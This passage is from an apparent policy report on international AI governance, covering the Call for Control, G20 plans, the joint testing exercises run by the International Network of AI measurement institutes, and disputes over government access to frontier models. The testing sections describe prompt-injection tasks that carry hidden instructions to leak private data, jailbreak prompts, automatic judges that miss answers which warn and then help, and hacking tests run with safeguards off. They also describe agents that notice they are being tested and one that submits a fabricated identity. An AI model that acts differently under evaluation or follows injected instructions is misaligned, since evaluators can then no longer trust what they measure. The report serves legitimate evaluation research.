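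Britain's absence surprised people more, because Britain had started the first safety institute and hosted the first AI safety summit. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thought it stayed out partly because its institute has special access to American models. He said the government would want to stay in step with Washington, but could have signed anyway and offered to broker an agreement with the Americans. Hughes reports these comments in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, along with Prime Minister Andy Burnham's answer that a British plan for the G20 would bring together initiatives such as Norway's. In the same UN speech, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States to defend critical infrastructure with AI, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*.

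Britain and the United States had already refused to sign the statement from the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* counted 61 countries that did sign, including China, India and Japan. That statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI in general and required little of its signatories. Far fewer signed the later call for mandatory testing.

Japan, India and South Korea were also missing from the first list, and their reasons are harder to establish. Japan has put years of work into the Hiroshima Process, whose voluntary reporting scheme the G7's digital ministers praised in a May 2026 declaration. The United States belongs to the G7, so Japan may see more value in a modest scheme with American support than in a stronger one without it. India may have been thinking about access, since Anthropic said in June that it was extending a restricted cybersecurity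 programme to selected Indian organisations. South Korea, which sells memory chips to the American industry and is building its own models, may expect to do better by dealing with Washington directly.

Dependence on the United States cannot be the full explanation, though. Germany and Canada signed even though both rely on American models and protection. Norway had even joined Pax Silica in May, four months before it launched the Call (Norwegian Government, *Norway joins the Pax Silica initiative*, 2026).

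A country that does not sign may still be willing to cooperate. Japan and France, which did not sign in September, had agreed in April to work more closely on the safety and security risks of AI models. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), Macron also supported a Japanese plan to host a future AI summit.

### A coalition led by Washington

Three months before the Call for Control, the heads of two frontier developers had proposed almost the reverse. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains on 17 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, according to two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC. The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition* summarises the account. Amodei wanted members to cooperate on access to frontier models, on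 the dangers of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and on a chip trade that would exclude China. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a forum that would set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do.

Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead. His office did not respond to requests for comment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*. If the report is right, Canada backed an American-led coalition in June and two initiatives without the United States in the autumn. These positions are broadly consistent with Carney's earlier argument at Davos for different coalitions on different issues.

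An American-led coalition would have the advantage of including the host government of all three companies. But the other members would depend on American goodwill, and the lunch took place days after the export-control directive against Anthropic. At a meeting of policy specialists in Ottawa that week, one participant said that some staff at frontier developers did not consider the American government a reliable partner on safety and wanted middle powers to do more. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* does not name the participant, and the remark is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of how common the view is.

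The G7 leaders pledged closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier models on the economy. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might give selected countries or companies access to restricted American models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, found that the G7 lunch produced no binding commitments. After Trump's speech in September, no one was willing to lead a coalition for common safety rules. The supply-chain part of Amodei's proposal is the closest to reality, because Pax Silica already exists.

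### Preparing the ground for the G20 and the UN

Critics of the Call for Control doubt that such statements are worth the time. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. He wanted governments to enforce existing laws, including European AI law and the laws against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. His argument applies well to the European Commission, which signed the Call and can already act against developers under its own law, but less well to Kenya or Moldova, which have no comparable power.

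One adviser at the Ottawa meeting said that "nothing would happen" if Carney demanded a pause in AI development, so Canada needed a coalition that companies would have to take seriously. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) similarly describes the Call for Control statement as "just a call to action", but also as a promising sign that middle powers are building the networks they need to coordinate.

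There is some evidence for this. The Paris Call cites the Call for Control as part of its groundwork, and five governments moved from one to the other in seven weeks. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly in September that the UN should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, like the one on climate change. Under a framework convention, states agree on principles and institutions first and negotiate detailed duties later. The climate precedent also supports Spielkamp's point about time. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, and the first binding emissions targets took effect in 2005. By early December 2026, the UN had no institution of the kind the Call proposes.

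The G20 could move sooner, and it includes both host governments. Prime Minister Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain would act as an honest broker and use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the aim was a compact among G20 members. He had asked the AI Security Institute for advice, and it replied that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

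Burnham offered four principles: human control, transparency about advances in the laboratories, independent verification of how developers manage risk, and making the most of AI's benefits. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico investigation, reports that the prime minister's team was still working on them the weekend before the hearing. Some British officials have two stages in mind. Members would first agree on technical standards that the companies could largely supervise themselves, then attempt a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. The first stage is easier because it requires little of the companies. It would leave Britain with something close to the Paris Call, though perhaps with Google, Meta and some Chinese developers included.

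The G20 has also shown that it can act without the United States, which did not attend the Johannesburg summit in 2025. The other members still adopted a declaration that covered AI, as Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes. But unless American policy changes during 2027, Burnham will have to choose between a compact on frontier AI that is weak enough for Trump to accept and a stronger one that the United States would ignore.

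Burnham takes over the presidency from Trump later in December at a summit in Miami, where the American hosts have planned no separate session on AI. The leaders' personal negotiators, known as sherpas, will probably settle the outline of any agreement at their first meetings, between December and March. The leaders are due to meet in Manchester in November 2027, but Burnham has said that would be too late to agree on safeguards.

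## How do states test AI models together, and what have they found?

Independent verification, one of the principles Burnham wants the G20 to adopt, would require governments to agree on how to test a model. Ten members have worked on this since November 2024 through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network): Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China does not belong, so the United States is the only host government in the Network, and the other nine members are middle powers. The members have published three joint tests, in which institutes from several countries examined the same models, and they issued their first common guidance in July 2026.

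### A network that dropped the word "safety"

The United States founded the group as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and hosted its first meeting in San Francisco. In San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted the present name and made the UK their coordinator. A press release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The Network now concentrates on the science of measurement, meaning methods that another institute could repeat to find out what a model can do.

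The US AI Safety Institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) by June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), its parent agency, the US standards body NIST, gives the American aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". The British release instead emphasizes public trust, which it says should speed up adoption. Governments with such different aims can agree on how to score a test more easily than on what score is safe enough, and the Network has never set a passing mark for a model's release.

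### How a joint test works

The best-documented exercise was published in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how every member except the United States tested AI agents, which are models that plan a series of steps and use software tools to carry them out. Singapore led the half of the exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

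The institutes first chose two current risks. Criminals already use generative AI to write phishing emails, and companies are giving agents access to customers' personal data. In some tasks, the user asked the agent for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. Other innocent requests contained a trap, such as a list of posts to publish in which one post included a password.

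Most public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, were written for chatbots, so the institutes next reworded questions like "how can I do this" as orders to do it. They also wrote simulated tools, so an agent that agreed to transfer stolen money could not move any. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on phishing and impersonation. The final set had 156 tasks and 132 tools in each language.

Translation into eight languages took more judgement than the institutes expected. Most institutes started with machine translation and had native speakers correct it. The code inside the tools caused the most trouble, because an agent will fail if a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool. Some changes were cultural, such as replacing M-Pesa, a mobile payment service widely used in Kenya, with Airtel Money in the Hindi version.

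Singapore then ran the tests on Moonshot, its open-source testing software, and recorded each agent's reasoning, its use of tools and its final answer. Two other models, called judges, graded these records. So did people from the institutes responsible for each language, who did not see the judges' marks on their own marking sheets. The exercise used two main measures:

pass rate = tasks that people marked as passed ÷ all tasks

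discrepancy rate = tasks on which a judge and a person disagreed ÷ tasks that people could mark

The criteria for passing depended on the request. An agent passed if it refused to find a fake passport, but failed if it refused an innocent request. It could also fail an innocent request because it could not use the tools properly, so a low pass rate does not mean that the agent did harm every time it failed.

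Finally, each institute explained the results in its own languages, and Singapore led the overall comparison.

### The pilot: one model, three scores

The first exercise, in October and November 2024, was much simpler. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and reading questions, some of which had no answer in the text (SQuAD2.0). They knew these benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they wanted to learn whether three institutes would get the same result. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the scores.

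| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading, score out of 100 | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after corrections | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, asking the model to reason step by step |

The mathematics scores initially differed by up to 6.5 points. The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that the differences came from how their software extracted the final answer and how long it let the model write. After they fixed this, the gap shrank to less than 2 points.

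The reading scores were harder to reconcile, because nobody had made a mistake. The Americans had spent more time on their instructions, and the same model scored 9.4 points higher for them than for the British. The American score came closer to what the model could do, while the British score showed what it did with little help. If the two institutes had worked separately and published only their scores, readers might have thought they had tested different models.

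The American team also ran a knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had given it worked examples only in English. The members concluded that native speakers should help design the next test.

### Ten languages

A second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, followed within three months. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarised it on 10 February 2025. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in languages including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Translating them produced more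 than 6,000 new prompts.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but it does not identify which model got which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, even in languages with plenty of training data, such as Mandarin and Japanese. Jailbreaks got past the safeguards most often, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. Surprisingly, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

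The reviewers found problems that a score would have hidden. One Telugu answer drifted into English and described the birthplace of the American actress Reese Witherspoon, whom the question had not mentioned. Even an accurately translated question can fail as a test. Canada's reviewers, who were marking Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that a copyright question about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

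The tests also showed how reliable an automatic judge was. The judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). It often failed to flag answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, one model explained what kind of sample was needed and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted this answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

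For the cybersecurity part of the exercise, the UK tested Mistral Large on about 130,000 samples from a benchmark France had developed and 800 from Cybench, a public set of hacking problems. Japan and South Korea translated the problems to see whether language affected the model's hacking ability. The summary does not give the scores, but it reports that the results were quicker to review because the institutes had agreed on the instructions in advance, which they had failed to do in the pilot.

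### Agents pass less often

According to notes from Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, members planned the agent exercise for April to July 2025 and wanted a more systematic way to choose risks. They published the results on 17 July, to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver, and posted the full report as a research paper in January 2026.

The larger agent, a closed model that the report calls Model A, passed between about 33% and 57% of the fraud and leakage tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The smaller, open-weight Model B passed between 14% and 35% and averaged 23%. Chatbots in the previous exercise had far higher pass rates, but the models and tasks were different, and a chatbot cannot fail by using a tool wrongly. In English, the agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the innocent tasks.

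A model could also appear safe because it performed poorly. Model B did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on the leakage tasks. Canada's institute examined the records and concluded that in Farsi the model was worse at following the attackers' hidden instructions and at operating the tools needed to carry them out, not more cautious. The institute expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved, which is a strong reason to repeat such tests on newer models.

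Some agents noticed that the situation was artificial. One made up a false identity, submitted it in an application for a US social security number, and then remarked that such simulations should be used responsibly. In the English tests, the reviewers found at least two cases like this for Model A and five for Model B. An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in real use, and the pass rates do not measure that difference.

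The automatic judges did worse than before. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. *International joint testing exercise*, the summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives averages of about 23% and 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people, although both judges were stricter in Mandarin. They often passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question, whereas people counted the first steps as a failure. An institute that relied on the judges alone would usually have overestimated how safe the agents were. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so human reviewers are most needed in those languages, though qualified ones may be hardest to find there.

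### What a 10-point gap is worth

It is tempting to rank the languages by pass rate, but the exercise was too small for that. Each agent attempted 156 tasks in each language, once. For a pass rate *p* measured on *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

With a pass rate of 46% this gives

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.078,

or about 8 points either way. On a much larger set of similar tasks, the agent's pass rate in that language could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 54%.

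A comparison between two languages combines the uncertainty in both results. If the results were independent, a gap would need to be about 11 points before chance was an unlikely explanation. Model A passed 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi, so its 10-point gap falls just short. But the institutes used the same tasks in both languages, and comparing the results task by task could give a more precise answer. For example, if 30% of the tasks had different outcomes in the two languages, the margin would be about 8.5 points and the gap would just exceed it. Nine languages also form 36 pairs, and about two of them would cross a 95% threshold by chance even if language made no difference.

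The largest differences pass this check. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 24-point gap between Model A's best and worst languages, or its lead over Model B in all nine. But the formula doesn't account for bad translations, broken tools or reviewers who mark differently, and these could affect some languages more than others. Seah and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures. Their figures also vary slightly within the report, with Model A's English pass rate given as 57% in the main text and 60% in France's section.

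The chatbot exercise was more precise. A score of 85% on all 699 prompts in a language had a margin of error of less than 3 points. To halve the 8-point margin for agents, the institutes would need about four times as many tasks, or 624 per language. People would then have to read more than 5,600 records, many of them long, for each model across the nine languages.

### When the test is at fault

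The UK led the other half of the agent exercise, which covered hacking and was mostly a study of testing methods. The EU's AI Office was one of the three members that ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The others were the UK and Australia. The United States took no part, but the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built.

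The institutes gave two open models, E and F, capture-the-flag problems, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. They used 40 professional-level problems from Cybench and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. Each model normally had ten attempts at each problem. The institutes then changed one condition at a time to see what affected the success rate.

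The models' results often varied between attempts at the same problem. On Intercode, Model E solved 39 of the 79 problems in some attempts but not in others, and Model F did so on 45. A single attempt at one of these problems could have suggested either that the model had the skill or that it didn't. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. For a dangerous skill, the average across attempts may also be the wrong number to report, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

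The institutes limited how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model could read and write. Doubling this limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E often used up its tokens by repeating a plan that had already failed, while Model F tended to end its attempts early. Stronger models may make better use of a higher limit, and the Network's 2026 guidance refers evaluators to other British research that found higher success rates on cyber tasks when the limit was raised. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, also affected the two models differently. One got worse at high temperatures and the other barely changed, but the report contradicts itself about which was which.

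The most worrying finding was that some of the tests were faulty. The testers detected problems with the practice computers, such as missing files or services that did not respond, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one case, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and that error alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Better models might have found a way around many of these faults, but a government that took the raw scores at face value could still have dangerously underestimated the models' hacking ability.

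### The common method

In February 2026, after the San Diego meeting, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which the members agreed, and few specialists would dispute them. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, match the test's conditions to its purpose, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and check the model's transcripts for errors. They should also state how uncertain the results are, report each test separately, write headline findings that policymakers can understand, and consider other languages and cultures.

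Members left five questions open. They had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to do first when money is short, how much to publish, or how flexible a reporting template should be. They also had not agreed on how to test a complete AI system, such as a customer service product, as opposed to the model inside it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers that three institutes wrote on some of these questions. Singapore wrote about testing complete systems, Canada about what evaluators should disclose, and France about working with limited resources. France advised evaluators to begin with the decision that a test will inform, try something small, and go further only if the first results justify it.

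The same post announced the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members completed the document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for a meeting in Seoul in July. It is for third-party evaluators, the companies and research groups that test models they did not build. It covers tests that use existing questions and that software can mark, with guidance on steps from choosing a benchmark to finding bugs.

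Much of the document responds to problems that the joint tests exposed. It says evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but may adapt their instructions to each model when measuring the most it can do. That rule deals with the 9-point gap in the pilot's reading scores. Evaluators should also compare automatic judges with human markers on a representative sample, run each question several times, keep full records and report margins of error. The document also warns about models that find the answers online or behave differently when they detect a test.

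Evaluators who adjust their instructions to get the best out of a model should do so on one set of questions and report the results on another. Otherwise, they may tune the instructions to those particular questions and overstate what the model can do. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score, though its document calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions usually matters more. The rule is hard to follow with a small test. If the fraud and leakage exercise had kept back a quarter of its tasks, it would have had 39 in each language for the final score, and the margin of error around a 46% pass rate would have been nearly 16 percentage points.

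Its omissions matter more for frontier models. It does not cover agents, although it says that much of its advice also applies to them and refers readers to guidance published elsewhere. It also leaves out red-teaming of a model's safeguards, human uplift studies, and tests of a model's propensities (how likely it is to behave in a certain way). It does not explain how to write new tests or interpret results.

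An evaluator could therefore follow every recommendation and learn how many virology questions a model answers correctly, but not whether the model would help a novice make a virus, whether its safeguards would stop that person, or whether an agent would exceed its instructions. The leaders who signed the Call for Control were most concerned about those three questions. Members have agreed first on the kind of test that is easiest to standardise, and said in Seoul that they would pay particular attention to agents next.

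### What working together adds

The clearest benefit of joint testing is that results become easier to compare. The three pilot teams could not have explained why their mathematics scores differed without seeing one another's code, and an institute testing alone would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Evaluators who never join an exercise should also benefit if they follow the guidance. But a shared method can spread a shared mistake, so it is still useful for institutes to run some tests independently.

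Middle powers are best placed to contribute language coverage. The United States ran a fourteen-language test by itself in 2024, but it needed other countries' speakers to find out why answers went wrong. Developers seem to have noticed the ten-language report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers from the developers' industry body, links to it. The link is only a modest sign of influence, because it does not show that any developer changed a model.

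The exercises have also spread skills. France, for example, noticed that the instructions asked the automatic judges to work out what kind of task they were marking, which the testers already knew, so it tried simpler instructions. Australia drew on five outside research groups, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). But the participants did not all gain the same experience. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no record that Canada or Kenya had run a model in any of the exercises.

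Joint tests have been much less useful for judging particular models. Anyone could already download the models in the first two exercises, and the report on agents does not name the ones it tested, so a ministry cannot use its scores to choose between products. The institutes warned that their February 2025 results did not indicate whether any system was safe or ready for release, and the Australian department says that the agent exercise was meant to improve methods, not to rank models. Anonymous results probably make it easier for governments to cooperate, since nobody has to criticise an ally's company, but they put no public pressure on the developer.

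Better methods will not remove every doubt about what a test score means. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it was very hard to ensure that evaluators can learn much from results about situations they have not tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, added that evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to full systems and groups of agents. The joint tests support that view, since automatic judges disagreed with people more often about agents than about chatbots.

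The Network has also been slow to test again. It published three exercises in the eight months to July 2025, but Adan and colleagues had found no fourth by October 2026. Members spent much of the time after July 2025 on the consensus list and the guidance. Meanwhile, frontier models became far more capable, and the British institute tested Claude Mythos on its own. The Network's published results come from older models, including two that solved only about one in ten of the Cybench problems.

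## Who decides which models smaller states can test or use?

The UK's AI Security Institute could test Claude Mythos in April 2026 because Anthropic agreed. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, and most other governments had no access to Mythos at all. Developers have always decided which outsiders may examine an unreleased model, and since June 2026 the American government has increasingly decided too.

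### Four levels of access

The simplest form of access is an ordinary account, which lets an evaluator question the model as any customer could after its release. A developer can also let a chosen institute use the model before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. Deeper access covers the model's internals, meaning its parameters, or weights, and the calculations it performs while producing an answer. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download.

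| Level | What an evaluator can establish | What stays out of reach | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get from the model | What it could do without its safeguards; any warning before release | The developer or the host government |
| Pre-release interface | Dangerous abilities before the public has them, especially if the safeguards are off | Why the model behaves as it does | The developer or the host government |
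| Model internals | Possible signs that the model recognises a test or hides an ability | How the developer uses the model in its own work | The developer or the host government |
| Downloadable weights | All of the above for that model except early warning, as often as the evaluator likes | Anything about closed models | Nobody, once the evaluator has a copy |

Switching off a model's safeguards can completely change a test result. On 1 December the AI Security Institute published a test in which OpenAI's models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run. The models ran without safeguards, and an evaluator with an ordinary account might have been refused and learned little about what they could do.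 The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than the institute had intended. Even so, the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Developers also frequently supply the American testing centre with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

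In the joint tests, some agents remarked that their situation was artificial. Evaluators who read only a model's answers cannot tell how often it noticed the test without saying so. Access to the model's internal activity might show this, although the methods for reading it are still immature. AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that Adan and colleagues use as a yardstick, sets open-ended questioning as the minimum and access to internals as the ideal.

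Nobody has settled how much access is enough. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Some security researchers do not know what kind of access a developer has given them. RUSI also warns against treating early access as better in itself, because tests before release are often harmless stand-ins for real attacks and reveal little about how a model performs in an actual operation.

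### Who ran the models in the joint tests?

An institute can take part in a test without interacting with the model. To find out how often this happens, Adan and colleagues classified each Network member's role in the three joint tests. The ten members had 29 roles rather than 30, because the United States missed the third test.

Testing a model involves two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access needed to run the test. Design authority has two levels, since an institute may set the rules or only contribute tasks under someone else's rules.

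An institute can help decide what a test contains without controlling how it is run and scored, or run a test without having designed it. Kenya had some say over the content of the agent exercise because it wrote some of the tasks, but Singapore ran them and scored them by its own rules. The EU's AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed.

In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. Singapore and the UK led and ran models every time, and the United States and Japan each did so once. Australia never led but ran models in two exercises, while France, South Korea and the EU each ran them in one. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs. Canada translated and marked answers in Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenya did in Kiswahili, so national wealth cannot fully explain who ran the models.

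The records have large gaps. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so the roles of the other seven members are unknown. Later reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, and an institute with no recorded runs may still have done some. The documents don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models, since either may have agreed to specialise in language. Where an institute ran no models, the reason was more likely a shortage of computers or staff, or a convenient division of labour, than restrictions by developers, because most of the models in these exercises were open-weight.

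Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects, two of which were Kenya's contributions to the joint tests. Teams that designed an evaluation but relied on someone else's infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The team behind Uhura, a set of test questions in six African languages, for example, reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their commercial interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI, so either company could have ended the work by closing an account.

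Sunbird AI in Uganda had much more freedom. It studied speech recognition with about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a charitable grant, and published the models it trained. Independent testing can therefore be quite cheap when an evaluator has its own model or an open one, but testing a closed frontier model also requires permission.

### Who received Mythos?

Anthropic judged its first Mythos model too dangerous for general release because it could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes twelve partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and more than forty other organisations that Anthropic did not name. The American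 government and the UK's AI Security Institute also had access.

Other governments had to ask for access, and many hoped to learn from the British institute's tests, as Reuters reported. OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Anthropic offered the EU Mythos in early June after weeks of talks. Most governments and central banks had access to neither model. Chatham House feared that they would come to depend on American companies for their cybersecurity, without the information to judge how serious the danger was.

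Keeping the group small was reasonable, since every new user is another possible source of leaks. But the choice of members also determined whose hospitals and banks would find their weaknesses first.

### The June withdrawal

By June Anthropic had two newer models with the same underlying abilities. Mythos 5 was for approved partners, while Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, was released to everyone on 9 June. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer.

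Officials were worried about a jailbreak. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the only method it had seen was narrow and exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Officials may have had a second reason for the directive. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026), an anonymous source told the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos 5.

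The legal basis was new because the department treated a foreigner's remote use of a model as an export, even when the model never left an American server. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. The order relied on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners everywhere, so a Norwegian hospital needed a licence just as a Chinese laboratory did.

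People outside the United States lost tools they were already using. SC Magazine UK reports that Legion, which makes legal software, sued the government because its developers in Canada had lost access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration across the cybersecurity industry, where firms had hoped to use the models to find and fix flaws.

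The EU also lost access to Mythos within days of being offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). As worded, the order applied to staff at the AI Security Institute too, who had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that the British government lobbied for an exemption, but that a source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one.

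Americans got Mythos back first. On 26 June the American government allowed Anthropic to supply it to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 1 July both models returned to all their former users, including those in allied countries. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities review its frontier models before release, which would give the government an earlier look at future models than it had before the dispute.

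In late June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. CNBC later reported that Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House says participation is voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

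### Britain loses its early look

The AI Security Institute's special position was less secure than it had seemed. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first letting the institute test it, although American bodies had done so. Anthropic had never excluded the institute before. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. OpenAI, however, had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

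On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies had launched three models two days earlier. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the order also led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. But that model came out more than three weeks before the order was first reported, and it is unclear whether Anthropic or the American government decided to withhold it.

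*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is also the time between the two newspaper reports. Even a short interruption matters, because a pre-release test is meant to find problems while the developer can still delay the launch. If the reports are right, the institute regained access nearly three weeks after the new models went on sale.

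The EU was further behind. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of negotiation but did not have Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### Ways to make access more secure

Most existing access to models comes from voluntary agreements. Companies have good reasons to work with institutes that bring expertise and cannot fine them. The British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But an institute that needs a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports worries that closeness to industry could affect impartiality.

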